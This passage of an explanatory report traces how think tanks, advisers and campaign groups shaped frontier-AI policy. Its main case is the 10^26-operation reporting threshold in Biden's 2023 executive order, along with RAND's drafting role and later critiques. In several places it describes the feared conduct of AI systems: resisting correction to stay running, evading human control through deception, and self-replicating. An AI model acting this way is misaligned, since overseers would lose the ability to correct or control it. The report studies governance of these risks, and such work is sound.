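# How think tanks, policy advisers and campaign groups shape government responses to the dangers of frontier AI

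## Who advises governments on frontier AI, and how does their advice reach a decision?

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Since 2023, governments in the United States, Britain, the European Union and China have written rules for these systems or set up public bodies to test them. Few officials had worked on the subject before, and much of what governments have done was first proposed by think tanks, university researchers, advisers on loan to a ministry, or groups that campaign for a particular law.

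Many of these proposals respond to worries about superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Developers train modern systems by rewarding the behaviour they want, but cannot yet reliably check what aims the systems have learned. A system can achieve almost any aim more easily if it stays switched on, has money and computers, and is free from interference. A system more capable than its overseers, with aims even slightly different from theirs, would therefore have reason to resist correction, and it might succeed. Many researchers reject at least one step of this argument. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called the idea that AI might kill humanity "preposterous", as the journalist Louise Matsakis (2023) noted in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. Others accept that people could lose control of such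 a system but think officials should address fraud and discrimination first.

Most governments cannot settle this dispute with their own staff. According to the *Annual Report 2025* (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute in London, decision-makers often lack basic information about what current systems can do, and expertise inside government bodies is usually scarce. GovAI trains people to fill this shortage, so it has an interest in making the claim. The claim is still believable, because specialists struggle too. When GovAI's researchers asked experts and forecasters about AI and biological weapons, they found that models had already passed capability levels that the experts had not expected until after 2030.

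### The organisations

A think tank is an organisation outside government that researches public policy and tries to get officials and legislators to use its findings. A campaign group asks officials, legislators or the public to back a stated position, such as a ban on superintelligence. A policy adviser is a person who counsels officials or legislators, whether as their employee, on loan to them or from outside. The same person can work for a think tank and advise a government at the same time.

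GovAI is one of a few institutes that work almost entirely on AI policy. It spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost double its 2024 spending, and ended the year with 40 full-time staff. Its researchers forecast how many models will cross various levels of training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) by 2028, which matters to any government that wants to write such a level into law. They also compared the cost of data centres in America and the United Arab Emirates. For 2026 they planned to study how AI could help someone attack an electrical grid, and how companies can comply with the new laws in California, New York and the EU. GovAI's other main activity is teaching. Some 18,000 people applied for its three-month fellowships in 2025, and about 80 got one (the source report gives both 74 and 81).

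Two other specialist groups focus more on national security. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University in Washington, studies AI in military and economic competition and translates Chinese policy documents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, in London, advises the British government on extreme risks, and its AI work includes proposals for reporting incidents.

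The general think tanks are older, and AI is one subject among many for them. RAND does much contract research for the American government, and its staff contributed to the 2023 executive order on AI. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace follows how China regulates AI. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) runs its own studies and publishes *Foreign Affairs*, a magazine that many officials read. Specialists write for the magazine to reach those officials, as Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security did with "How to Prevent an AI Catastrophe".

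Among the campaign groups, ControlAI presses legislators to support a ban on superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute is best known for its open letters. In March 2023 it called for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In October 2025 it gathered signatures for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

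Opponents of regulation have built their own organisations. The Abundance Institute, a think tank in Utah, argued in 2025 for a federal bar on state AI laws. Leading the Future, a political committee with money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spends money to help elect candidates who want lighter rules. Few of these opponents spend much time on whether superintelligence could escape control. They usually argue that early rules would entrench large companies, slow useful products and give China an advantage.

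These groups are recent. In October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, Matsakis found several new AI policy groups in Washington, most with links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that had made AI catastrophe one of its priorities. One of them, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, had launched that August and said it had already met with two dozen lawmakers. Matsakis thought the new groups were too alike in outlook, and that lawmakers would need to listen to people with other views.

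### Where research stops and lobbying starts

In ordinary speech, research means finding something out, advocacy means arguing for a course of action, and lobbying means urging a particular decision on the people who will make it. The law defines these terms differently, and a non-profit's lawyers care about the legal definitions.

Most American non-profits in this field take one of two forms, both named after sections of the tax code. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income; in return, it must stay out of election campaigns and limit its lobbying. By default, lobbying may not make up a "substantial part" of its activities, but Congress never set a numerical threshold. A charity that wants certainty can choose a spending test instead. It may then spend on lobbying 20 per cent of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purposes, 15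 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. For a charity that spends $11.9 million, as GovAI did in 2025, the limit would be about $745,000.

That test counts fewer activities as lobbying than most people would expect. For example, an institute might want developers to be required to report their largest training runs. A study that sets out the evidence fully and fairly is research, even if it ends by endorsing a bill. A newspaper article arguing for such reporting is advocacy, and normally does not count towards the allowance. A letter urging a senator to vote for the bill is direct lobbying. An email asking supporters to telephone the senator is "grassroots" lobbying, which has its own, lower limit. A meeting to press the Commerce Department to issue the same requirement as a regulation does not count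 as lobbying, because the tax rules concern legislation.

The other form, a 501(c)(4) organisation, exists to promote "social welfare" and may lobby for that purpose without limit, but its donors cannot deduct their gifts from taxable income. Some groups run one of each. The Center for AI Safety, a research charity in San Francisco, has a 501(c)(4) sister organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. Legal form is a poor guide to an organisation's daily work, though. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns in public, is a 501(c)(3), and so is GovAI's American parent body.

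Registration follows a different statute, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, which does cover contacts with senior executive branch officials. An organisation that employs lobbyists must register once its lobbying spending passes a set sum. An employee counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months. Public testimony and comments on the public record are exempt. Matsakis wrote in 2023 that the Center for AI Safety had recently registered its first federal lobbyist.

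British law restricts charities' purposes more tightly but requires fewer lobbyists to register. A charity may campaign to change the law if the change would further its charitable aims, but changing the law cannot be its purpose, and it may not support a political party. A group that exists only to seek a ban on superintelligence would struggle to qualify, but it can operate as an ordinary non-profit company without a charity's tax advantages. The register of consultant lobbyists, which Parliament created in 2014, covers firms that contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. It doesn't cover an organisation's own employees or meetings with ordinary members of Parliament, so a think tank or campaign group can send its own staff to brief MPs without registering. Departments publish lists of ministers' meetings with outsiders, but usually months later and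 with only a few words on the subject.

### The routes into government

Written evidence is the most open route. An American agency publishes a request for comment, anyone may answer, and the answers usually go on the public record. GovAI's page on Markus Anderljung, its director of policy and research, lists responses to the White House science office, to a Commerce Department agency that was studying AI accountability, and to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). GovAI asked NIST to put more weight on unlikely but catastrophic risks in its draft guidance on managing AI risk. An agency's leaders decide what to do with such advice, often after the White House has reviewed the draft. An agency making a binding rule must respond to serious objections or risk losing in court, but it has no such duty when it makes a general request for information. In Britain the minister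 decides. Evidence to a parliamentary committee goes into the committee's report, which the government answers and can reject.

Evidence submitted to a government review may have no effect. GovAI responded to the call for evidence for Britain's Future of Compute Review and emphasised risks from the use of computing power. After publication, GovAI complained that the review had missed a significant opportunity by not addressing how to ensure that people use computing power responsibly.

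Testimony lets outsiders make their case in public, and legislators can cite it as a reason to act. In July 2023 a Senate subcommittee heard from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. The committee's leaders choose the witnesses, so an invitation often shows that somebody on the committee already wants to hear the argument. After the hearing, the members decide whether to put any of the witnesses' advice into a bill, and the full legislature decides whether the bill passes.

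Private briefings leave far less trace. In September 2025 GovAI and the British Foreign Policy Group held a closed roundtable on Britain's place in international AI policy and whether it could mediate between America and China. Between 10 and 15 experts attended under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The rule makes officials franker, but it also prevents anyone outside the room from matching a sentence in a policy paper to the person who suggested it. A briefing leads to a decision only if the official or legislator who hears it has the power to act or takes the idea to someone who does.

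A group can also draft a bill itself. Legislators with small staffs often welcome a draft, and in California outside organisations appear openly as the "sponsors" of a bill. The member who introduces it decides what goes in, the legislature's lawyers put it into proper form, and colleagues amend it in committee. If it passes, a president or governor can veto it. In Britain government lawyers draft government bills, but a backbencher may introduce a bill that a campaign group wrote. Ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable, so such a bill seldom becomes law without their support.

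Some outsiders advise governments on secondment, working in a government or legislative office while an outside body pays their salary. Anderljung went on secondment from GovAI to the British Cabinet Office, where he advised on how the country should regulate AI. In 2025 GovAI had more people on secondment than before, including at Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Ministers make the formal decisions, but they mostly choose among the options in the paper they are given, which a secondee may have written. There is a separate dispute over who pays for these posts and what the funders get in return.

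Expert panels shape policy but don't have the final say. Anderljung served as a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which describes how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The independent chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, the European Commission judged whether it was adequate, and each company decided whether to sign. The division is even clearer in an OECD expert group, where the experts report and the member governments choose what to adopt.

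Policy advisers can also take jobs in government. Alumni of GovAI's programmes have gone to the US Senate and to Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. About 60 per cent of the fellows hold a longer-term post in AI governance a year after finishing, though that figure includes posts at companies and other think tanks as well as in government. In its account of its policy work, GovAI lists events, secondments and seats on panels, but doesn't link any of them to a changed decision. This is normal for such reports, because influence is much harder to show than access.

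### Three accounts of how ideas enter policy

The best-known account of how policy advice reaches a decision is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), by the American political scientist John Kingdon. It describes three streams that run separately: the problems that compete for policymakers' attention, the ideas and solutions that specialists inside and outside government keep developing, and politics, which covers elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Occasionally the streams meet in a "policy window", a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide, so that change becomes possible. "Policy entrepreneurs", people who put their own time and resources into a proposal, try to persuade officials that their existing solution fits the problem that has just gained attention.

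So the solution often comes before the problem. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that attention moves on too fast for anyone to start designing a policy once it arrives, and that most policy windows close unused. Applied to AI, this predicts that laws will follow an alarming event or a change of leadership more closely than any advance in research, and that the text a government adopts will be older than the event that made it urgent. A major rule that passed in a quiet year, or one whose central idea nobody had proposed before the crisis, would count against Kingdon's theory.

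Kingdon's framework is popular partly because it is flexible. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 3,459 English-language journal articles that cited it between 2014 and 2022, of which only 334 said in their abstracts that they applied or tested it. They also report the complaint that scholars use Kingdon's terms but define them differently. In hindsight, almost any success looks as if it came through a policy window. Kingdon also set out to explain how subjects reach the agenda, which is only part of the process of making a law. Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, asks why governments never adopt some policies that reach the agenda.

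Carol Weiss, an American sociologist, doubted that one should look for a decisive moment. In "Research for policy's sake" (1977), she argued that officials seldom do what a particular study recommends and use research mainly to understand a problem. Concepts and findings reach officials from many places over years, until they seem like common sense and officials can't name the source. Weiss called this the "enlightenment" function of research. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career between research and education policy, thinks it is far more common than the direct use that people assume is normal. Weiss later warned that half-true and oversimplified ideas reach officials in the same way.

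If Weiss is right, AI think tanks should change the words officials use before they change the rules officials write, and a search for the one report that changed a minister's mind should usually fail. The phrase "frontier AI" may be an example, though its route into government is uncertain. Anderljung and colleagues defined "frontier AI" models in a paper of July 2023, and by September the British government had renamed its new AI unit the Frontier AI Taskforce. But the paper had co-authors at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and four companies founded a Frontier Model Forum the same month, so officials could just as easily have picked up the word from industry. Two months is also faster than the gradual spread of ideas that Weiss described. Her account is hard to use as a guide to evidence because outsiders can hardly distinguish influence without a traceable source from no influence.

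The third account gives experts the most power. Haas (1992), in his *Introduction* to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a common policy project. Their influence begins when officials face a problem they do not understand, though it often takes a shock to make officials admit this. Officials then turn to the specialists, whose explanations of cause and effect help define the state's interests. If the specialists gain posts in ministries and international secretariats, their influence can outlast the shock. The case studies in the special issue include nuclear arms control, whaling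 and the protection of the ozone layer.

Haas observed that when the evidence is ambiguous and experts split into camps, politics tends to settle the matter. Some of his contributors assumed that leaders defer only to advice that serves goals they already had. John Ikenberry, writing on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found that agreement among economists mattered only in areas away from political conflict. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most later research had dealt narrowly with groups of scientists and relied on single cases.

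AI experts fit Haas's definition in part. The specialist institutes and the companies' safety staff look much like an epistemic community. GovAI surveyed 51 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society and found overwhelming support for many safety and governance practices. AI researchers as a whole do not look like one, as LeCun's remark suggests, and a survey of 51 people is little evidence of what the rest of the profession thinks. Haas's account therefore predicts that outside experts will have most effect on technical questions where they agree, such as how to test whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, and least on whether to ban superintelligence. It also predicts that countries which listen to the same experts will end up with similar rules. Haas's contributors checked such claims by comparing what officials believed before and after the experts arrived, and by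 comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not. The same method works for AI.

A hostile government is the hardest test of the three accounts, and they differ most on what would happen under one. If Kingdon is right, the policy window closes and good advice has no effect until another opens. Weiss's account suggests that the vocabulary and the understanding of the problem will survive, even among officials who dislike the earlier rules. On Haas's account, much would depend on whether the experts already held government posts by then, and on whether the new leaders still felt uncertain enough to need them.

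## How did concern about uncontrollable AI become a reporting rule in Washington?

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the federal government about any AI model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times more than any developer was known to have used at the time. Researchers had suggested that threshold in print in July, and a RAND scientist had suggested it to a Senate subcommittee in September. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but the threshold remained in use.

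### Why count computation?

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) that governments would have to act before a dangerous model existed. The 24 authors came from think tanks, universities, AI companies and a law firm, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

They argued that developers can predict roughly how well a bigger model will do on its training task, but not which particular abilities it will gain, so a dangerous one can appear without anybody noticing. Safeguards often fail against users who try to get round them. Once somebody publishes or steals a model, others can copy it and strip the safeguards out, and no regulator can recall it. The abilities that worried them included helping a non-expert to make a biological weapon, mounting catastrophic cyberattacks, producing highly persuasive disinformation, and "evading human control through means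 of deception and obfuscation".

A rule that applies before training needs a test that officials can use at that point, but nobody had a reliable way to tell whether a planned model would have any of these abilities. The authors therefore looked for something that developers knew before training and that tended to rise with the danger. Their simplest candidate was training compute.

For the kind of model behind today's chatbots, engineers estimate it with a short formula:

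compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in the training text. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition, and in about four more when the training program works out how to correct the error. Suppose a company trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model of 2024:

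6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This model would exceed the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 and reach a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26. Doubling both the parameters and the tokens would quadruple the compute to 1.44 × 10^26, which would exceed the American threshold too.

According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip many developers used at the time, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. Ten thousand of them would therefore need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, and longer in practice, because chips never run at full speed for a whole training run.

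Heim and Koessler, who were both at GovAI, also explain why a count of operations is related to danger. A model trained with more compute usually has a lower "loss", meaning it makes smaller errors in predicting text. A lower loss usually brings better performance on useful tasks. A more capable model can usually do more harm, because criminals can do more with it, because its own aims may be wrong, or because more people come to depend on it. Each of these links is only a correlation, and Heim and Koessler call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

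They preferred a compute threshold to the alternatives for practical reasons. Companies plan large training runs carefully, so they know beforehand how much compute they will use. A cloud provider can check the amount without seeing the model's design or data. With a given method, a developer can't cut compute to stay below the threshold without getting a weaker model. The threshold also spares small companies, because a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million on Heim and Koessler's estimate, which assumed cheap chip rental. Anderljung and colleagues had put the cost near or above $100 million.

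*Frontier AI Regulation* gives the number only in an appendix, after the words "for example". It makes no definite recommendation and lists problems with using a compute threshold. Better methods would let developers get the same abilities from less compute every year. Someone could also take a freely published model from just below the threshold and train it further. For the first problem, the paper suggests a threshold that would fall automatically as new models did better on standard tests, much as some sums in American law rise with inflation. For the second, it suggests light rules on publishing models within a factor of ten or a hundred of the threshold.

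They also considered applying the rules only to models likely to outperform the best one already proved safe. Such a rule would adjust automatically as officials learned more. But a new model can have less compute and better data than an old one, and a regulator would struggle to predict which would be more capable. Counting operations was simpler, and they thought it useful even if it measured danger badly, because a blanket exemption below 10^26 operations would let small and academic developers know for certain that the rules did not apply to them.

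### What the order required

The order called the systems it was concerned with "dual-use foundation models". The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many settings, that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2023) quoted it in a commentary three days after the signing.

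The order then gave three examples of such a risk, all of which had appeared among the four in *Frontier AI Regulation*: helping non-experts make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons; powerful cyberattacks; and "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation" (Federal Register, 2023). The paper's wording of the third example is almost identical. Either a drafter worked from the paper, or both texts drew on an earlier one. The match is unusually direct evidence that an idea from this research reached the law, though it does not show who brought the words into the White House, since anyone could download the paper. In Carol Weiss's account, ideas seep into government until nobody can name their source, so such matches should be rare.

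Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing these models or had shown that they intended to. A company had to report its current and planned training, and how it protected the process against sophisticated attackers. It had to state who possessed the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, and how it guarded them. It also had to submit the results of its "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully, and describe what it had done in response.

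NIST, the federal standards institute, was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and "the possibility for self-replication or propagation". The last item, a model's ability to copy itself or spread, comes closest to the fear that people could lose control of a model. Concern about uncontrollable AI therefore appeared in the order twice, in the definition and in the list of tests. Neither passage included instructions for a company that found such an ability.

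The compute threshold decided who had to report. The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define the covered models and update the definition regularly, and it supplied temporary lines in the meantime:

- 10^26 operations for models in general.
- 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes.
- 10^20 operations per second for a computing cluster in a single data centre. The owner had to report where it was and how powerful it was. At full speed, a cluster on this line would reach 10^26 operations in under 12 days.

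Section 4.2 also directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on their machines, and to make their foreign resellers check customers' identities.

Biden used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for the part about foreign customers. For the part about American developers he used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct industry for the national defence. He therefore did not need a new statute from Congress, but this left the rule vulnerable. While the order was in force, the Federation of American Scientists pointed out in *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* that the next administration could overturn the reporting duty, or a court could strike down this use of the Act.

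The order did not require companies to get a licence, and section 4.2 gave officials no power to stop them from training or releasing a model. Heim and Koessler noted that the section did not require companies to run red-team tests or secure their weights either, although a company that reported doing neither would look irresponsible. As of July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above the threshold of 10^26 operations, and researchers estimated that only one model exceeded the lower threshold for biological models. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly reports, but never finished it.

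### RAND and the drafting

RAND staff took part in the debate from early 2023. In March its president, Matheny, told a Senate committee that the expertise needed to assess AI is concentrated in the private sector (*Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, 2023). Matheny and Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, had worked together on technology policy in the Biden White House. Matheny had also recruited Ben Buchanan there to help with AI policy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan told the Examiner that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff.

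On 19 April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. Politico described the email that October in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Alstott wrote that he had shared the plan with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that the plan was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document and its attribution off the public internet. Jeffrey Hiday, a RAND spokesperson, confirmed the email's contents and said Alstott made the request because the plan was not yet final.

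Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, also urged Congress to adopt licensing, Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in their outline for a law. Opponents came from inside and outside the industry. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in June that licensing "looks like picking winners". Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected that only a few companies would be able to comply and that the rule would entrench them.

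Alstott made his public case on 19 September at *Advanced Technology* (2023), a hearing of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee chaired by Maggie Hassan, a Democrat. Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Alstott gave the senators six recommendations in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (2023). Biden signed the order 41 days after the hearing.

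| What Alstott recommended | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them, and check who is running very large computations | Owners report clusters, but only much bigger ones; identity checks concern foreign customers |
| Developers keep models secure against theft and leaks, perhaps from 10^26 operations | Developers above 10^26 operations report what security they have |
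| Independent assessors review these models before training, during it and before release; unsafe models may have to wait | Developers report the results of their own tests; section 4.2 creates no power to hold a model back |
| Companies and government share safety problems in a legal safe harbour | Section 4.2 creates no safe harbour |
| Sellers of synthetic DNA, and of the machines that make it, check their customers | Section 4.4 promotes screening by DNA suppliers, largely through conditions on federal research money |
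| The law requires screening of synthetic DNA above a set length for dangerous sequences | The same part of section 4.4, with no general legal duty |

The order addressed many of the same issues but imposed weaker duties. It asked companies to describe their security and share their own test results. Alstott had wanted security itself to be required, along with outside reviewers who could delay a release, as the aviation regulator reviews rocket launches. The order also set a much higher threshold for reporting clusters. Ten thousand A100 chips can perform about 3 × 10^18 operations a second, roughly a thirtieth of the level at which the order required a report.

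RAND had also worked on the order in private. In December 2023 Politico's Brendan Bordelon published a second article, on the drafting. According to VentureBeat, a technology news site, he found that RAND researchers were key influences on the order's requirements. The following year a Republican senator gave more detail from the article in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to the letter, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. Matheny had acknowledged shortly before the signing that RAND was helping, and a spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions.

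The senator was Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the committee, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). In a letter dated 13 September 2024, less than two months before the presidential election, he asked RAND to explain its role in detail, name everyone who had worked on the order, and list its federal funding for work on AI and misinformation, all within two weeks. He argued that the order would protect established AI companies, and he linked RAND to those companies through its grants and through Matheny's seat on a trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. He also claimed that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in Alstott's testimony.

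Cruz had a point if "captures" means that the order covered most of the same subjects, but not if it means that the White House adopted Alstott's proposals, which differ from the order most clearly on independent assessment. He exaggerated in other places too. He wrote that the order let officials monitor every company developing an AI model or even thinking about it, but the temporary thresholds limited the reports to models larger than any that companies had officially reported. He also described the order as a plan to control what Americans could see and share, but section 4.2 gave nobody power over what a model may produce. Its closest provision was the duty to report tests of whether software could influence events.

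RAND's staff had answered the charge of undue influence the year before, when Sella Nevo told VentureBeat that Politico had adopted "a conspiratorial tone". Nevo ran a RAND centre on biological threats and had co-written a RAND report on protecting model weights. He said RAND had given policymakers research and analysis for decades: "It is literally what we do." He said neither he nor his centre had known about the order in advance. He also argued that its provisions on weights were already in the voluntary commitments AI companies had made to the White House months before his report came out.

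His last point affects how much of the order can be credited to RAND. Supplying written drafts is about as direct as outside influence gets, and the dates of Alstott's plan and testimony are consistent with that influence. But the companies had promised to protect their weights by July, the figure of 10^26 was in print the same month, and the phrase about evading human control appears in *Frontier AI Regulation* and not in Alstott's testimony. Without RAND's help, the White House would probably still have had most of the ingredients. RAND may have made the most difference by supplying ready-to-use text when the White House wanted an order quickly. The sequence fits John Kingdon's account of policymaking, since Alstott was circulating his solution six months before the signing. The White House still left out control over who could build such systems, which he had pressed for hardest in the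 spring.

### The repeal

Republicans had tried to rescind the order before the election. Cruz proposed an amendment to do so at a committee meeting in July 2024, but it failed by 14 votes to 12 on party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024). After the election, he asked the Justice Department to investigate whether foreign organisations should have registered as foreign agents, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024). One of them was GovAI, the institute where much of the work on compute thresholds had taken place. GovAI told FedScoop that it was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if they required it.

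On 20 January 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which cancelled a list of Biden's orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that the list included the order that created the federal reporting duty, which had lasted less than 15 months. Trump could cancel the order without Congress. A statute would have been harder to pass, but he would have needed Congress to repeal it.

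In its last weeks, the Biden administration also used the 10^26 threshold in an export regulation called the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Trump administration later withdrew. California and New York laws still use the same figure to determine which developers they cover.

Trump issued his own order on advanced AI in June 2026, and the Congressional Research Service found some of the order's tasks similar to those in Biden's. Defense One (2026) reported that it encourages companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release, down from 90 in an earlier version. Participation is voluntary, and the order forbids federal agencies from imposing licensing, which Alstott had promoted in the spring of 2023.

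### How well does compute stand in for danger?

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, published the best-known critique of compute thresholds in 2024, when she led the research arm of the AI company Cohere. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

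Part of her case is that methods keep improving, which Anderljung and his co-authors had conceded in their appendix. If developers needed half as much compute each year to reach a given level of ability, a model that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take about 1.25 × 10^25 in 2026, an eighth of the threshold. That rate is only an illustration, but under any steady improvement a fixed threshold lets through more capable models every year. The order dealt with this by requiring the Secretary of Commerce to keep the threshold up to date, which is weaker than an automatic adjustment because it depends on the Secretary's willingness to act.

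Developers can also make models more capable in ways that the formula doesn't count. They can train a small model on the answers of a large one, a method called distillation, to get similar abilities with much less compute. They can adapt a finished model to a new task, usually with less than 1 per cent of the compute used in its original training. They can also have a model use more compute on each question, by reasoning through many steps or by trying many answers and keeping the best.

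Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, focused on this last method in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). If a user can make a model much more capable by using more computation for each answer, a model below the line may become as powerful as one above it. A regulator could try to add the compute used for answers to the compute used for training, but then the same model would fall inside or outside the law depending on how someone used it. Ord also pointed out that an older model soon stops improving with more computation per answer unless researchers do substantial work, so simply running GPT-4 for 100,000 times as long would probably waste most of that compute.

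Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, a less capable model that OpenAI had released about six months earlier, in 2025. Epoch's explanation was that OpenAI had found it more rewarding to train a smaller model further, especially in reasoning, than to build a bigger one. These are estimates, since OpenAI does not publish the figures. If they are right, a compute threshold set between the two models would have covered only the weaker one.

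It also weakens part of Heim and Koessler's 2024 argument. They advised regulators to count only the first large training run, because the later stages usually used about 1 per cent as much compute. They knew that later improvements could raise a model's ability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, but they doubted that a model could overtake rivals trained with far more compute. They expected the link between compute and ability to weaken slowly. Models trained at length to reason arrived less than a year after the first version of their paper, and the advice to ignore later training now looks much less safe. The EU's AI Act does better on this point, because one of its recitals counts the later stages too.

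The compute threshold for biological models had weak support from the start. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether it made sense. Researchers had little evidence that specialised biological models improve with compute as regularly as language models do, and data quality matters much more for biological models. These models also take about a hundredth of the compute that language models do, so a low threshold could cover many laboratories.

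A fixed compute threshold can catch too many models as well as too few, and catching too many is a growing problem for general models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's threshold of 10^25. A regulator expecting a handful of reports could receive dozens, many about models no longer near the frontier.

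Defenders of thresholds accept most of this but reply that a compute threshold is only a first filter. Heim and Koessler propose that crossing it should lead to a report and a closer look, and that the company's obligations should depend on what that look finds. Other regulators work similarly. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration, and makes a full assessment only if it does. The EU requires special checks of online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users, though a platform with 44 million may be just as harmful. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can argue that a model above 10^25 operations does not pose a systemic risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) also treats compute as a first filter, separate from thresholds based on measured abilities or estimated risk.

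A crude threshold is easier to justify when little is required of the companies that cross it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) defends registration duties on this ground. If the threshold is wrong, some companies will do more paperwork than regulators intended, but the government will learn who is building what. The paper accepts that a rule restricting how companies may release models would need a careful weighing of costs and benefits, and criteria that officials can change. By that standard, Biden's order was a reasonable use of a poor measure, because it required little more than information. Alstott's plan for assessments partly meets the standard too, since the assessors' findings, rather than the count of operations, would have decided whether a model was delayed.

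The paperwork argument is a reply only to the complaint that the threshold catches some models needlessly. It doesn't address dangerous models that stay below the threshold, which is the failure that Hooker, Ord and the case of GPT-5 all point to. That failure matters most to people who worry about losing control. Heim and Koessler propose combining compute with other measures, such as tests of what a model can do or the number of people who use it. Those measures would have caught GPT-5. But testers need a finished model, and a model has no users until its developer releases it. The reason for counting operations was to cover the period before training, and for that period regulators still have nothing better than a lower threshold.

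## How did outside experts shape the response in Britain, the European Union and China?

Britain, the European Union and China heard much the same warnings in 2023 as Washington did, sometimes from the same people, but they responded differently. Britain set up an institute to test models and still has no law on how companies develop them. The EU wrote binding duties for developers. China backed an association of existing institutes that mainly represents the country abroad. These differences are a problem for Peter Haas's theory, which predicts that governments that listen to the same experts will end up with similar rules.

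| | Who pressed for action | Through which office | What the government adopted | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Company heads, think tanks and advisers to the prime minister | 10 Downing Street and the technology department | A summit and a testing institute | Legal duties for developers |
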